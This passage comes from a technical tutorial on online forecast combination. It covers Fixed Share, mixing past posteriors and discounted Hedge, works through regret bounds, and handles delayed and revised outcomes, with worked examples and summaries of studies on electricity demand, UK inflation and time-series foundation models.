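new weight = (1 − α) × Hedge weight + α/K.

With three experts and α = 0.03, Hedge weights of 0.98, 0.02 and 0 become 0.961, 0.029 and 0.010. No weight can fall below α/K, so even after years of poor forecasts, an expert's weight is only a limited factor below the leader's. The rule still needs only one weight per expert and little more computation than Hedge.

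Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth compare this kind of sharing to a weak restart in *Putting Bayes to sleep*, because it moves the weights slightly back towards their starting values at every step. Dynamic model averaging does something similar when it adds Raftery and colleagues' small constant c to every probability. With three models and c = 0.00033, this amounts to sharing out about 0.1% of the weight at each step.

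### Hedge over every sequence of experts

A simple but slow way to follow a changing best expert is to run Hedge, treating every possible sequence of experts as a single expert. Fixed Share gives exactly the same forecasts without listing the sequences.

The sequences need unequal starting weights. Suppose that at each step the best expert stays the same with probability 1 − α and is otherwise drawn at random from all K experts. Each sequence's starting weight is its probability under this model. For two experts, two steps and α = 0.1, the sequence "A, then A" starts at 0.475 and "A, then B" at 0.025.

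Let A lose 0 and B lose 1 in the first step, with β = 0.5:

| Sequence | Starting weight | Weight after the first step |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| A, B | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| B, A | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
| B, B | 0.475 | 0.2375 |

The sequences that use A in the second step have a total weight of 0.4875, and those that use B have 0.2625. After normalising, A gets 0.65 and B gets 0.35. Fixed Share reaches the same figures directly, because the Hedge update turns 0.5 and 0.5 into 0.667 and 0.333, and sharing turns these into 0.65 and 0.35. Over 720 steps there would be 2^720 sequences, but Fixed Share would still store only two numbers.

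### The bound for k switches

The guarantee follows from the one for unequal starting weights, in which ln(1/w) replaces ln K. Here w is the starting weight of the best sequence. For a sequence with k switches in T steps, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, obtain

regret ≤ C/η + ηT/8, where

C = (k+1) ln K + k ln(1/α) + (T−1−k) ln(1/(1−α)).

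The first term of C accounts for which expert is best in each period, and the other two terms account for when the switches happen. C is smallest at α = k/(T−1), the actual frequency of switching. With the best η, the regret is then at most √(TC/2). For squared error in a known range, the ηT/8 term disappears and the bound is C/η.

The next table compares these bounds with the earlier dHEDGE bounds, for three experts and 8,760 hours. Each rule uses its best settings for the number of switches, with η = 1/2 for squared error.

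| Switches in the year | Best α | Fixed Share | dHEDGE | Fixed Share, squared error | dHEDGE, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 232 | 668 | 25 | 279 |
| 12 | 0.0014 | 679 | 1,499 | 211 | 951 |
| 52 | 0.0059 | 1,284 | 2,406 | 753 | 1,951 |

Fixed Share's bound is about half of dHEDGE's or less in every row. The difference is largest for rare switches and squared error, because Fixed Share doesn't have to discount old losses during the long periods without a switch. Herbster and Warmuth also give an algorithm for bounded losses whose extra loss depends on the number of switches, the number of experts and the total loss of the best sequence, but not on the length of the run.

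The forecaster still has to guess the number of switches, but a bad guess does limited harm. With 12 switches and an α four times too large, the bound rises by about 9%. In *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms*, Bousquet shows how to tune α automatically for a small extra loss, though the memory needed grows with the length of the run. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues instead let α and η decrease over time. Each time η falls, their rule raises the old weights to a power slightly below 1, which flattens them as dHEDGE does.

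### The switch after 100 steps, reworked

In the earlier example, A loses 0.2 per step and B loses 0.4 per step for 100 steps, and then they swap losses for the next 100. A forecaster who switched from A to B at the swap would lose 40 over the 200 steps.

| Rule | β | B's weight just before the swap | Steps until B overtakes A | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Hedge | 0.5 | 0.0001% | 100 | 60.1 |
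| dHEDGE, γ = 0.95 | 0.5 | 6% | 14 | 46.6 |
| Fixed Share, α = 0.01 | 0.5 | 3.7% | 20 | 46.3 |
| dHEDGE, γ = 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.01% | 14 | 43.3 |
| Fixed Share, α = 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.3% | 9 | 42.6 |

The total losses in this example are nearly equal, so the large difference between the bounds overstates the practical difference. The recovery time in dHEDGE doesn't depend on β, but in Fixed Share B's weight has to grow from its minimum, and it grows faster when β is smaller. A smaller β also makes the weights more sensitive to noise. With β = 0.1, a single step in which B's loss happens to be 0.6 lower than A's quadruples B's weight relative to A's.

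The size of the old lead matters much less in Fixed Share than in dHEDGE. If A had led by 0.6 per step before the swap instead of 0.2, dHEDGE would need 27 steps instead of 14, and Fixed Share with β = 0.5 would need 23 instead of 20.

Fixed Share is also better at exploiting a small but lasting difference. If A is always better by 0.02 per step, dHEDGE with β = 0.5 leaves B with 43% of the weight, because old evidence fades before much builds up. Fixed Share leaves B with 25%.

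Choosing α involves the same kind of compromise as choosing γ. With β = 0.5, an α of 0.1 cuts recovery to 6 steps but leaves the worse expert with 27% of the weight. An α of 0.001 leaves that expert with only 0.4%, but recovery takes 36 steps.

### Mixing past posteriors

Fixed Share gives an expert that led last week the same portion of the shared weight as one that has never led. This wastes information when the same few experts keep returning to the top. In *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, Bousquet and Warmuth (2002) instead keep the earlier weight vectors (the "posteriors") and divide the fraction α in proportion to an average of them. A former leader had a large weight in many of those vectors, so it gets a large part of the shared weight.

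The advantage of mixing past posteriors over Fixed Share depends on the number of experts. In the town, the day model is best for 12 hours and the night model for the next 12. Let β = 0.1 and let α = 0.08, which corresponds to about two switches every 24 hours. With the town's three models, Fixed Share takes 4 hours each evening to give the night model more weight than the day model. If we add 297 models that always lose 0.6, each expert gets only a 300th of the shared weight, and the night model needs 11 hours to overtake the day model. Mixing past posteriors reduces this to about 4 hours, because the useless models have never had much weight and so receive little of the shared weight.

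Separate weights for day and night would already handle the town's pattern, so mixing past posteriors is more useful when regimes return at unpredictable times.

The guarantee is less favourable than this example suggests. Bousquet and Warmuth describe the bound as the length of an encoding of the best sequence. It contains a one-off term for identifying the m experts that ever lead, plus ln m for each period instead of ln K. However, the term for the timing of the switches counts twice. With 300 experts of which two ever lead, each switch saves ln(300/2), or about 5.0, and adds roughly 1 + ln(T/k). The bound therefore improves on Fixed Share's only if switches come more often than about once every 55 steps. This is true of the town's series but not of hourly data with monthly switches.

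A direct implementation also has to store every past weight vector. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues avoid this by storing one extra number per expert, its largest past weight, shrunk a little at every step. Their method shares weight among the experts in proportion to these numbers, and its bound is slightly better than the original. For the town over a year, their formula shrinks the stored numbers by about 4% per hour, so a model that had 90% of the weight 12 hours ago still counts as having 55%.

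### Switches, intervals and discounts in one analysis

The forecaster may care about regret against a switching sequence, regret over the past week, or discounted regret. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that a single bound for Fixed Share covers all three.

They multiply the regret in each step by an importance between 0 and 1. Let U be the sum of these numbers. Let R be the importance in the first step, plus all later increases in importance, plus the number of switches if the importance stays at 1. Then, with the best α and η,

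regret ≤ √(U/2 × (R ln K + U × h(R/U))),

where h(x) = −x ln x − (1−x) ln(1−x). The different kinds of regret correspond to different choices of importance:

- For a sequence with k switches, every step has importance 1, so U = T and R = k + 1.
- For one interval, the importance is 1 inside it and 0 outside. It rises once, so R = 1 and U is the interval's length.
- For discounted regret, the importance grows gradually towards 1 at the latest step. The increases add up to at most 1, so R = 1 again, and U is the effective memory.

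Decreases in importance add nothing, which is why an interval may end at any time without affecting the bound.

For three experts and an effective memory of 20 steps, the bound on discounted regret is 7.1, about twice dHEDGE's 3.3. The same 7.1 applies to every interval of up to 20 steps, and the forecaster doesn't need to choose the discounts beforehand because the update doesn't use them. For any week of hourly data, the bound is 25, compared with 9.6 for a tuned Hedge restarted at the beginning of that week. The bound is larger because the forecaster doesn't know when the interval starts. The best α and η still depend on U, so one setting can't be the best for both a day and a year.

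### Letting several discount factors compete

Another approach keeps discounting but learns the discount factor. Bernaciak and Griffin do this in layers:

1. For each discount factor in a list, combine the original models using their discounted scores, by either mixing or picking. Each result is a "meta-model".
2. Score the meta-models in the same way, discount those scores too, and mix or pick again.

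More layers can be added, and the forecaster has to choose a single discount factor only for the last one. An earlier method, dynamic model learning, is the special case with two layers that selects one candidate in each and doesn't discount in the second, so it looks for the discount factor with the best overall record. Discounting in the second layer too lets the preferred discount factor change over time.

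The swap between A and B shows why this can help. A forecaster could run two copies of dHEDGE with β = 0.5, one with γ = 0.9 and one with γ = 0.99, and choose between them by their own losses, discounted at 0.95. Before the swap, the slow copy is ahead because it gives B almost no weight, whereas the fast copy gives it 20%. After the swap, the slow copy would need 49 steps to prefer B. The fast copy prefers B after 7 steps and overtakes the slow copy after 9. The forecaster therefore gets the slow copy's long memory before the swap and most of the fast copy's speed after it.

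The second layer adds its own regret. If it uses tuned plain Hedge, with five discount factors and a year of hourly data, the combination's total loss is at most 84 higher than that of the best of the five copies, or 0.01 per hour. If the second layer discounts at 0.99, its average excess loss over recent steps is at most 0.09 per step. The worst-case excess loss per step is therefore much larger when the second layer switches quickly between discount factors than when it chooses one for the whole run.

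Bernaciak and Griffin report that in simulations their averaged forecasts beat the other methods and were less sensitive to the settings than those of a single discounted layer. The framework also did best on exchange rates, where it had 32 to 2,048 forecasts to combine in each period. They use United States inflation, for which they had only four models, to illustrate the framework's limits.

### A slow and a fast weighter for foundation models

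Lee and colleagues use only two memories to combine a foundation model with a linear model. Every 200 time steps, their system, AdapTS, refits the linear model and updates three sets of weights:

- The slow weighter is plain Hedge, with η = 0.5 and all past losses.
- The fast weighter is the same rule applied to the last five updates only.
- The merge weighter is a further Hedge rule that treats the slow and fast combinations as two experts.

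If the slow weighter gives the foundation model a weight of 0.9, the fast weighter gives it 0.3, and the merge weighter gives the fast weighter 0.6, the model's final weight is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54.

Lee and colleagues tested AdapTS on nine data sets, including electricity use, weather and road traffic, with forecasts 30, 96 and 336 steps ahead. They measured absolute error relative to a simple seasonal forecast's. AdapTS reduced the error of all five foundation models in all 129 comparisons. The average reduction was about 13% for Moirai, 10% for VisionTS and 4% for TTM, which was generally the most accurate of the five. An update took 0.38 seconds on two processors, compared with about 15 minutes for retraining TTM on the new data. AdapTS was also 5.9% more accurate than the retrained TTM on the four data sets used for that comparison.

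All five foundation models date from 2024, and the tests used small versions of Chronos and Moirai, so forecasts from newer models may need less correction. Much of the gain comes from having a second forecaster fitted to the series. The linear model alone was more accurate than TTM in 18 of the 27 combinations of data set and horizon, and mixing the two was better than either in all 27.

To see what the weighters contribute, Lee and colleagues removed them one at a time. The errors below are averages over the foundation models.

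| Data and steps ahead | Full system | Slow weighter only | Fast weighter only | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers, 30 | 0.770 | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.799 |
| Weather, 336 | 1.537 | 1.542 | 1.537 | 1.763 |
| Electricity use, 96 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 1.008 | 1.027 |
| Road traffic, 30 | 0.757 | 0.763 | 0.764 | 0.787 |

Weighting by past losses clearly helped, but the kind of memory made little difference. Plain Hedge alone was at most about 1.2% worse than the full system across the 27 combinations. The fast weighter alone matched the full system almost everywhere except on the two largest data sets, electricity use and traffic.

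The fast weighter isn't especially fast either, since five updates cover 1,000 time steps, or six weeks of hourly data. With η = 0.5, a forecaster whose relative error is 0.1 lower in all five gets 56% of the weight, whereas the slow weighter would give it 99% after two years. The fast weighter may therefore help partly by keeping the weights close to equal, as well as by reacting to change.

### Fixed Share on UK inflation

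Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, apply Fixed Share to a series with an obvious break. They forecast monthly consumer price inflation in the United Kingdom from 1 to 24 months ahead, using three experts:

- SARIMA, a seasonal time-series model that uses only past inflation
- a "macro" model, which applies boosted decision trees to 36 economic and financial series
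- a "micro" model, which applies the same method to statistics on the price changes of individual products, from about 90,000 price quotes a month

The weights start equal, and the combined forecasts begin in 2007. The loss is the absolute error in percentage points, and the parameters are η = 0.5 and α = 0.02. The table gives the mean absolute errors before and after the start of 2020.

| Months ahead | Fixed Share, 2015–19 | SARIMA, 2015–19 | Fixed Share, 2020–24 | SARIMA, 2020–24 | Macro, 2020–24 | Micro, 2020–24 |
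|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.139 | 0.136 | 0.344 | 0.392 | 0.361 | 0.358 |
| 6 | 0.147 | 0.150 | 0.351 | 0.427 | 0.422 | 0.340 |
| 12 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.412 | 0.424 | 0.466 | 0.416 |
| 24 | 0.172 | 0.178 | 0.427 | 0.581 | 0.411 | 0.427 |

Before 2020, SARIMA was more accurate than the micro and macro models at every horizon, and the combination's error was only 1.2% higher than SARIMA's on average. After 2020, the combination beat SARIMA at all 24 horizons, by 16% on average.

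Most of the gain didn't require the price quotes. Combining SARIMA with only the macro model beat SARIMA by 13% after 2020, and adding the micro model reduced the remaining error by 2.9%. Combining separate models also worked better than giving all the data to one model. Measured relative to SARIMA, a single set of boosted trees with every input did about 20 percentage points worse than the combination before 2020 and 4 points worse afterwards.

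The choice of η made little difference. When Chen and colleagues re-chose it each month from 21 values between 0.25 and 1.25, using the errors of the last 60 months, the average error changed by less than 0.3% in both periods. They also tried setting η with AdaHedge, which performed poorly, unlike in Ballarin and colleagues' study of United States growth. They kept α at 0.02 in all these comparisons. They chose this value from the formula k/(T−1), and it implies about four switches in 215 months.

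Even an α of 0.02 has a strong influence here because the losses are small. Twelve months ahead, SARIMA's error before 2020 was 0.032 points lower than the macro model's. With η = 0.5, this raises SARIMA's weight relative to the macro model's by only 1.6% a month, while sharing pulls the weights back towards equality. In the combination of these two models, SARIMA's weight averaged just 62%. The pull is stronger at longer horizons because the rule repeats the sharing step for every month ahead. At 24 months, 38% of the weight is always split equally, whatever the past errors.

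The combination is therefore never very far from a plain average, and we can't tell from the comparison with SARIMA how much the changing weights improved on equal weights. The choice of experts also involved some hindsight, because Chen and colleagues included the macro and micro models only after a test on errors from the whole period up to 2024 found that they outperformed the others sometimes or overall. The years after 2020 contain only one surge in inflation, so the result needs repeating in other countries or periods.

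### Choosing a rule for the kind of change

Fixed Share is the natural first choice when the best expert changes rarely and abruptly. It has the best guarantee of the simple rules, and a forecaster can set α from a rough guess at how often these changes occur. If the losses are small in the chosen units, η needs to be large enough that differences in loss affect the weights more than the sharing does.

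When regimes recur, the choice between Fixed Share and mixing past posteriors depends mostly on the number of experts. With only a handful, Fixed Share returns weight to a former leader about as quickly as mixing past posteriors does. Mixing past posteriors is worth the extra complexity when there are hundreds of experts and only a few ever lead, unless a calendar already predicts the changes.

Discounting handles slow drift better than Fixed Share does. Suppose A's advantage over B falls steadily from 0.2 per step to −0.2 over 400 steps. With β = 0.5, dHEDGE with γ = 0.95 starts to give B more weight than A about 20 steps after B becomes better, while Fixed Share with α = 0.01 takes more than 40. The delay adds little loss in either case, because the experts are nearly equal around the crossing. If the speed of change varies, running several discount factors in competition is safer than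 using one, provided that the series is long enough to tell them apart.

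## Outcomes that arrive late or are later revised

In the examples so far, the outcome of each forecast was known before the next forecast was due. When a grid operator issues a forecast every hour for demand 24 hours later, 23 earlier forecasts still have no outcome each time a new one goes out, so the latest loss in the weights belongs to a forecast issued a day ago. An outcome may also change after it is first published, for instance when a grid company corrects its meter readings.

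### The price of a fixed delay

Let d be the number of earlier forecasts that still have no outcome when a new one is issued. Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002), in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences*, showed that a forecaster gets the smallest worst-case regret by running d + 1 separate copies of the method, which take turns. With hourly forecasts made 24 hours ahead, one copy handles every forecast for 01:00, another handles every forecast for 02:00, and so on. Each copy learns the outcome of its previous forecast before its next turn, so no copy has a delay. *Aggregating Strategies for Long-term Forecasting* (2018) confirms that this also works for prediction with expert advice.

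If the regret without delay is at most f(T), the copies together have a regret of at most (d+1) × f(T/(d+1)). Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, extend this to delays that vary, by adding a new copy whenever all the existing ones are waiting for an outcome. For tuned Hedge, the bound with a fixed delay is

regret ≤ √((d+1) × T ln K / 2).

A delay of d = 23 therefore makes the bound 4.9 times as large. For squared error in a known range, where the bound doesn't grow with T, the same delay makes it 24 times as large, raising it from 2.2 to 53 for three experts.

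No rule can avoid this in the worst case. *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (2016) repeats Weinberger and Ordentlich's argument for experts. Suppose the losses change unpredictably every d + 1 steps and stay the same in between. The forecaster has to choose the weights for each block of d + 1 steps before seeing any of that block's losses, so the T steps are equivalent to only T/(d+1) steps with losses d + 1 times as large. Real losses rarely follow this pattern. When they are random and come from the same distribution throughout, Joulani and colleagues show that a delay adds a fixed amount to the regret instead of multiplying it.

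Separate copies have a practical drawback, which Flaspohler, Orabona and colleagues (2021), in *Online Learning with Optimism and Delay*, point out: each copy learns from only one in d + 1 losses and ignores the rest. They analyse a single set of weights that uses every loss as soon as it is known. For Hedge, their general theorem gives

regret ≤ (ln K)/η + (2d+1) × ηT/8,

which is the familiar bound when d = 0. The best η is now √(2d+1) times smaller. For d = 23 and 720 hours, β rises from 0.90 to 0.98, so the weights should react more gently when losses come late. With three experts, the guarantees compare as follows:

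| Hours | No delay | d = 23, separate copies | d = 23, single Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 | 20 | 97 | 136 |
| 8,760 | 69 | 340 | 476 |

A single Hedge has a weaker guarantee than separate copies, but it may still be the better choice on a short series. Flaspohler and colleagues combined six models that forecast temperature and rainfall in the western United States several weeks ahead. They made only 26 forecasts a year, and the outcomes of two or three were always still unknown, so separate copies would each have received only six to nine losses a year.

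To reduce the harm from the delay, they filled in each missing loss with a guess, by default the latest known loss. Their most accurate rule, DORM+, needs no learning rate and bases its weights on the combination's regret towards each expert, much as MLpol does. Over ten years, its errors were 0.3% to 1.4% lower than the best single model's in three of the four tasks and 1.5% higher in the fourth. A delayed version of AdaHedge beat the best single model on rainfall but not on temperature.

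### A memory shorter than the delay

Discounting can only act on losses that have arrived, so late outcomes delay its response to a change. In the earlier example where experts A and B swap loss rates, dHEDGE with γ = 0.95 needed 14 steps to prefer B. If every loss arrives 24 steps later, it needs 38. Cutting the effective memory from 20 steps to 2 shortens the wait only to 25 steps, and chance still puts the worse expert ahead 19% of the time instead of 0.1%.

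A delay does more harm when the best expert changes again before the losses arrive. In the town, the day model is best for 12 hours and the night model for the next 12, and a forecaster picks the model with the largest dHEDGE weight. If the forecasts must go out 12 hours earlier than before and the models stay just as accurate, the forecaster always picks the model they would previously have picked 12 hours earlier.

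| γ | Effective memory | Loss over 24 hours, no delay | Loss over 24 hours, 12-hour delay | Hours on the wrong model, 12-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.4 | 9.7 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 12 |
| 0.99 or 1 | 100 or more | 6.0 | 6.0 | 12 |

The delay reverses the ranking of the settings. With γ = 0.5, which was the best choice without a delay, the forecaster now uses the night model for most of the day and the day model for most of the night. Its loss of 9.7 is higher than the backup model's 9.0, so the combination does worse than all of its experts. Guessing that the missing losses equal the latest known one would not help, because that loss comes from the wrong half of the day.

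The example is extreme because the delay exactly matches the length of each regime. But an effective memory shorter than the delay is still risky unless the best expert usually stays best for much longer than the delay.

### Correcting models that cannot be retrained

Kim and colleagues tested Hedge under a long delay. The experts were again the frozen base model, the static corrector and the online corrector. A forecast could be used to update the weights and the online corrector only after all 96 of its outcomes were known.

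The seven benchmark data sets were four series from electricity transformers and one each for weather, electricity use and exchange rates. The base models were the linear model DLinear, the neural network PatchTST, and two foundation models, Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM. Each of the 28 pairs of data set and base model was run five times. The table gives the change in mean squared error relative to the base model alone.

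| Method | Average change | Worst pair | Pairs improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge over all three experts | −4.0% | +0.15% | 25 of 28 |
| Hedge without the static corrector | −2.4% | +0.47% | 21 of 28 |
| Static corrector alone | −2.2% | −0.09% | 28 of 28 |
| Online corrector alone (DLinear and PatchTST only) | +7.9% | +65% | 8 of 14 |

The largest gain, 11.5%, came from one of the transformer series with Chronos-Bolt. The online corrector had 96% of the weight there on average, so Hedge was mostly selecting one expert rather than mixing them. The static corrector was the safest method on these data because it never made a forecast worse on average. However, it could not follow errors that changed over time, and it gained less than 1% on that same transformer series.

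Waiting for complete outcomes can also make adaptation less effective. PETSA, another method for adapting a frozen model, normally learns from the part of a forecast whose outcomes have already arrived. It lowered DLinear's error on the exchange rates by 19.9%, but the reduction fell to 3.3% when Kim and colleagues made it wait for all 96 steps.

They then applied the method to electricity demand in seven European zones. The base model was each national grid operator's published next-day forecast, which only the operator can retrain. The zones are ordered by the operator's forecast error, smallest first.

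| Zone | Static corrector | Online corrector | Corrector fitted on held-out data | Hedge over three experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | +1.0% | +84.9% | +102.0% | −0.5% |
| Italy | −9.8% | +48.2% | +55.5% | −10.1% |
| Croatia | +0.1% | +35.2% | +38.5% | −0.3% |
| Belgium | +0.5% | +20.6% | +23.0% | −0.1% |
| Portugal | −2.8% | +1.1% | +2.8% | −2.4% |
| Germany | −25.1% | −20.5% | −16.3% | −25.0% |
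| Hungary | −41.1% | −57.5% | −55.8% | −57.3% |

Hedge lowered the average error in every zone, although in Denmark and Belgium the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. In Denmark, the fair comparison is with the online corrector, which was one of the three experts and would have raised the error by 85% if used alone. The corrector that raised the error by 102% was not an expert. It has the static corrector's design but learned from the smaller held-out data set.

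More impressively, the same rule worked well in both Denmark, where almost any correction does harm, and Hungary, where correction more than halves the error. The operators' forecasts are almost equally accurate in Germany and Portugal, but the online corrector helps in Germany and slightly hurts in Portugal, so the operators' accuracy alone would not have shown which zones to correct.

This caution makes the average improvement smaller. Shifting the operator's forecast by the average of its recent errors improved six of the seven zones, all except Denmark, and by more on average than Hedge did (18.1% against 13.7%).

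### What the bound explains

The regret bound is a reason to include the base model as an expert. With a suitable learning rate, the combination's average loss can't stay above the base model's by a fixed amount forever, whatever the correctors do. The bound also depends on the length of the series relative to the delay. In the exchange-rate test, where 95 forecasts are always outstanding, the worst-case guarantee after about 1,500 forecasts is only about as strong as it would be after 16 undelayed forecasts.

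The bound for a single delayed Hedge does not explain the figure of 0.15%. With losses between 0 and 1 and Kim and colleagues' fixed rate of η = 0.1, the bound on that series is about 3,600, more than twice the largest possible total loss. The best rate would reduce it to about 400, or 0.26 per forecast, which is still far too large to be useful. Kim and colleagues' losses also have no fixed upper limit, because they divide the squared errors by the base model's average error on held-out data. For the effect of the delay, they cite Weinberger and Ordentlich, and Joulani and colleagues. Those proofs concern separate copies of an algorithm, but the combination here is a single Hedge, which Flaspohler and colleagues' theorem covers.

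The small losses therefore hold for these data sets and experts. Kim and colleagues give three conditions for expecting similar results elsewhere, each drawn from an experiment that went wrong.

### Experts that change during the delay

An expert should change little between issuing a forecast and having it scored. Kim and colleagues found this when they added PETSA's correction module as a fourth expert. The module learns quickly, so by the time the losses on its old forecasts arrived, they measured an outdated version of it.

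On one of the transformer series, with DLinear as the base model, the combination's error was then 1.22% above the base model's and higher than any of the four experts' errors. At any one moment, the combination's forecast can't be worse than the worst expert's. But if the weights keep arriving late, each expert can have a large weight just when it is doing badly, as happened in the town with γ = 0.5.

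Slowing the module down removed the problem:

| Learning rate of the added expert | Hedge over four experts | Added expert alone |
|---|---|---|
| As published | +1.22% | −0.11% |
| Ten times slower | −0.40% | −0.83% |
| A hundred times slower | −0.63% | −0.09% |

At the slowest rate, the module was no better on its own than at the published rate, but it did not make the combination worse. This suggests that the module's speed caused the problem, rather than its accuracy. Kim and colleagues chose the slower rates after seeing the test results, so the table helps to diagnose the failure but doesn't show how well a slower module would do on new data. The bound allows any sequence of losses, so it still holds with a fast expert, but it is too loose to rule out an increase of 1.22%.

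A weighting rule that reacts quickly has a similar problem even when the experts are slow. Kim and colleagues replayed their experts' forecasts with BOA in place of Hedge. On the electricity zones, the two rules were practically equal when outcomes arrived promptly, but BOA fell behind Hedge by 1 percentage point on average, and by 3.3 in the worst zone, when outcomes arrived 30 days late. They attribute this to BOA's reliance on recent evidence that was already stale. On the benchmarks, Fixed Share was 1.4 points behind Hedge with α = 0.01 but matched it with α set to one over the number of scored forecasts. The replay scored each rule using its average weights over the run, which penalizes rules whose weights change a lot, so these gaps probably overstate the disadvantage.

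### Too few known outcomes

The series must be long enough to fit the correctors, set the starting weights and leave Hedge time to learn. Delayed outcomes leave less data for all three. Kim and colleagues require at least H forecasts for fitting the online corrector, where H is the number of steps each forecast covers, in addition to those reserved for the starting weights. They base this rule on the failed exchange-rate test described earlier, which had only 120 forecasts for fitting with H = 192. The same pair improved with H = 96 and 303 forecasts. One pair is weak evidence for an exact threshold, but it is clear enough that a bad start does more harm when outcomes are delayed.

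On the weekly influenza series, only 98 to 146 test forecasts ever received an outcome. A corrector fitted on the held-out data and then kept fixed beat the combination in all 50 comparisons, by 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points, because Hedge had too few outcomes to identify which expert should get more weight.

A longer delay also makes any mistake in the starting weights more harmful. The correction by recent average errors, which started with far too much weight in the earlier Danish example, did more damage when outcomes arrived 30 days late. With that delay, adding it as a fourth expert turned a 6.5% improvement in Belgium into a 16.0% deterioration.

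### Provisional and settled outcomes

Official figures for electricity demand in Europe appear in provisional form within hours and in settled form up to three months later, after the grid companies have checked their meters. An operator who wants up-to-date losses has to learn from the provisional figure, even if the settled one finally counts. Kim and colleagues tested this by varying which version the system learned from and which version they judged it on. The table gives the change in squared error relative to the operator's forecast, always measured on the settled figures.

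| Zone | Average difference between versions | Learning from provisional figures | Learning from settled figures, no extra delay | Learning from settled figures, 30 days late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 0.6% | −53.2% | −52.7% | −46.9% |
| Portugal | 2.2% | −0.1% | −9.3% | −9.2% |
| Croatia | 2.6% | −0.6% | −15.6% | −15.7% |
| Belgium | 3.2% | +0.2% | −9.4% | −6.5% |
| Denmark | 3.9% | +0.4% | −12.2% | −11.2% |
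| Germany | 5.9% | −25.0% | −53.1% | −43.7% |
| Italy | 9.4% | +6.2% | −68.4% | −50.3% |

The forecasts in the third column are the same ones that showed gains in all seven zones when judged on provisional figures. Judged on settled figures, they show gains in only four, and two of those gains are less than 1%. In Italy, a gain of 10.1% becomes a loss of 6.2%.

A correction learned from provisional figures can increase the error against the settled ones. Suppose the operator forecasts 610 MW, the provisional figure is 600 MW and the settled figure is 656 MW. A corrector that learns from provisional figures lowers the forecast to 600 MW. This removes a 10 MW error against the provisional figure but increases the error against the settled figure from 46 to 56 MW. None of the experts' forecasts account for the revision, and no weighted average can remove an error that they all share.

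The third condition is therefore to learn from the same version of the outcomes that will be used to judge the forecasts. In these data, it was worth waiting 30 days for that version. The extra delay reduced the improvement by less than 3 percentage points in four zones and by between 6 and 18 in Hungary, Germany and Italy, but all seven zones still improved. Kim and colleagues could not test the full delay of three months, because setting the starting weights would have used up 291 of the 297 held-out forecasts. An operator whose settled figures take three months to arrive therefore can't rely on the 30-day result.

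Much of the gain in Italy comes from a difference in level. Multiplying the operator's forecast by the usual ratio of settled to provisional demand for each hour of the day reduced the error there by 82%, more than Hedge did. The same method raised the error by 33% in Hungary and by 66% in Denmark, where the ratio had changed by about 3 percentage points since the training years.

Revisions can also affect the weights even without a corrector. *Adaptively stacking ensembles for influenza forecasting with incomplete data* (McAndrew and Reich, 2019) combined 21 models of influenza-like illness in the United States. Health officials revise the figures every week, so the scores of past forecasts keep changing. McAndrew and Reich recomputed the weights each week from the latest version of all the season's data so far, and always split about 7% of the total weight equally among the models. The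 weights swung from one model to another when this equal share was close to zero. With the 7% share, the combination beat equal weights over seven seasons and did about as well as fixed weights trained on earlier seasons.

A forecaster using Hedge can handle revised outcomes without restarting if the old forecasts are still on file. If a revision changes an expert's loss from 0.3 to 0.5, multiplying its weight by β^0.2 gives exactly the weight it would have had with the right loss from the start. In dHEDGE, the exponent must also shrink with the age of the loss. If γ = 0.95 and the revision arrives 60 steps later, the exponent is 0.009 instead of 0.2, so the correction hardly changes the weights. By then the provisional loss has already had almost all its influence on the forecasts.

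## Errors shared by all the models, and the equal-weight average

If three models forecast 100, 102 and 105 MW and demand turns out to be 90 MW, the combined forecast will be at least 10 MW too high for any β and γ, because weights that are non-negative and sum to one keep it between 100 and 105 MW. Each model's error is a shared 10 MW plus an individual part of 0, 2 or 5 MW. Changing the weights can reduce the individual part of the combined error but leaves the shared 10 MW unchanged.

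Models trained on the same history often share an error after a sudden change, and corrections learned from provisional data can cause one too.

### Leaving the range

Negative weights can correct a shared error. Weights of 3 and −2 on the forecasts of 100 and 105 give exactly 90. But these weights also magnify small changes. If the second forecast rises to 106, the combined forecast falls to 88. Such results are hard to explain to users. Weiss and colleagues mention an official estimate of United States GDP that combined two other estimates but lay outside their range.

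A simpler way is to subtract the average of recent errors, which econometricians call intercept correction. Suppose the models suddenly start to forecast 10 MW too much. A discounted average with γ = 0.95 removes 5.1 MW of this after 14 days and 9.4 MW after 56 days, while γ = 0.99 removes 1.3 and 4.3 MW. If the errors are independent and average zero, the correction only adds noise, which raises the mean squared error by 2.6% with γ = 0.95 and by 0.5% with γ = 0.99.

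### Regression corrections with several memories

MELO, the method that Wang and colleagues tested on French electricity demand, combines both ideas. It adds "correction experts" to the pool, each of which uses the formula

corrected forecast = a + b₁ × (model 1's forecast) + … + b₇ × (model 7's forecast).

The coefficients can be negative and need not sum to one, and the intercept a can correct for a drop in demand that none of the models predicted. Every day, each correction expert refits its coefficients by least squares, discounting past squared errors by its own γ. Fifteen of these experts have nominal memories from 20 to 5,000 days, and a sixteenth does not discount past errors.

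MELO then weights all 23 forecasts (seven original and 16 corrected) with a simplified version of MLpol, which bases weights on regret. These final weights are again non-negative and sum to one, but the combination can still fall outside the range of the original forecasts because the corrected forecasts can.

The seven models were a forecast that repeats the previous day's demand, a ridge regression, a generalised additive model (which adds up smooth curves for temperature, season and other variables), two boosted-tree models and two neural networks. Wang and colleagues froze them at the end of 2018 and used them to forecast average daily demand on 746 days from January 2019 to January 2021. The table gives root mean square errors in MW.

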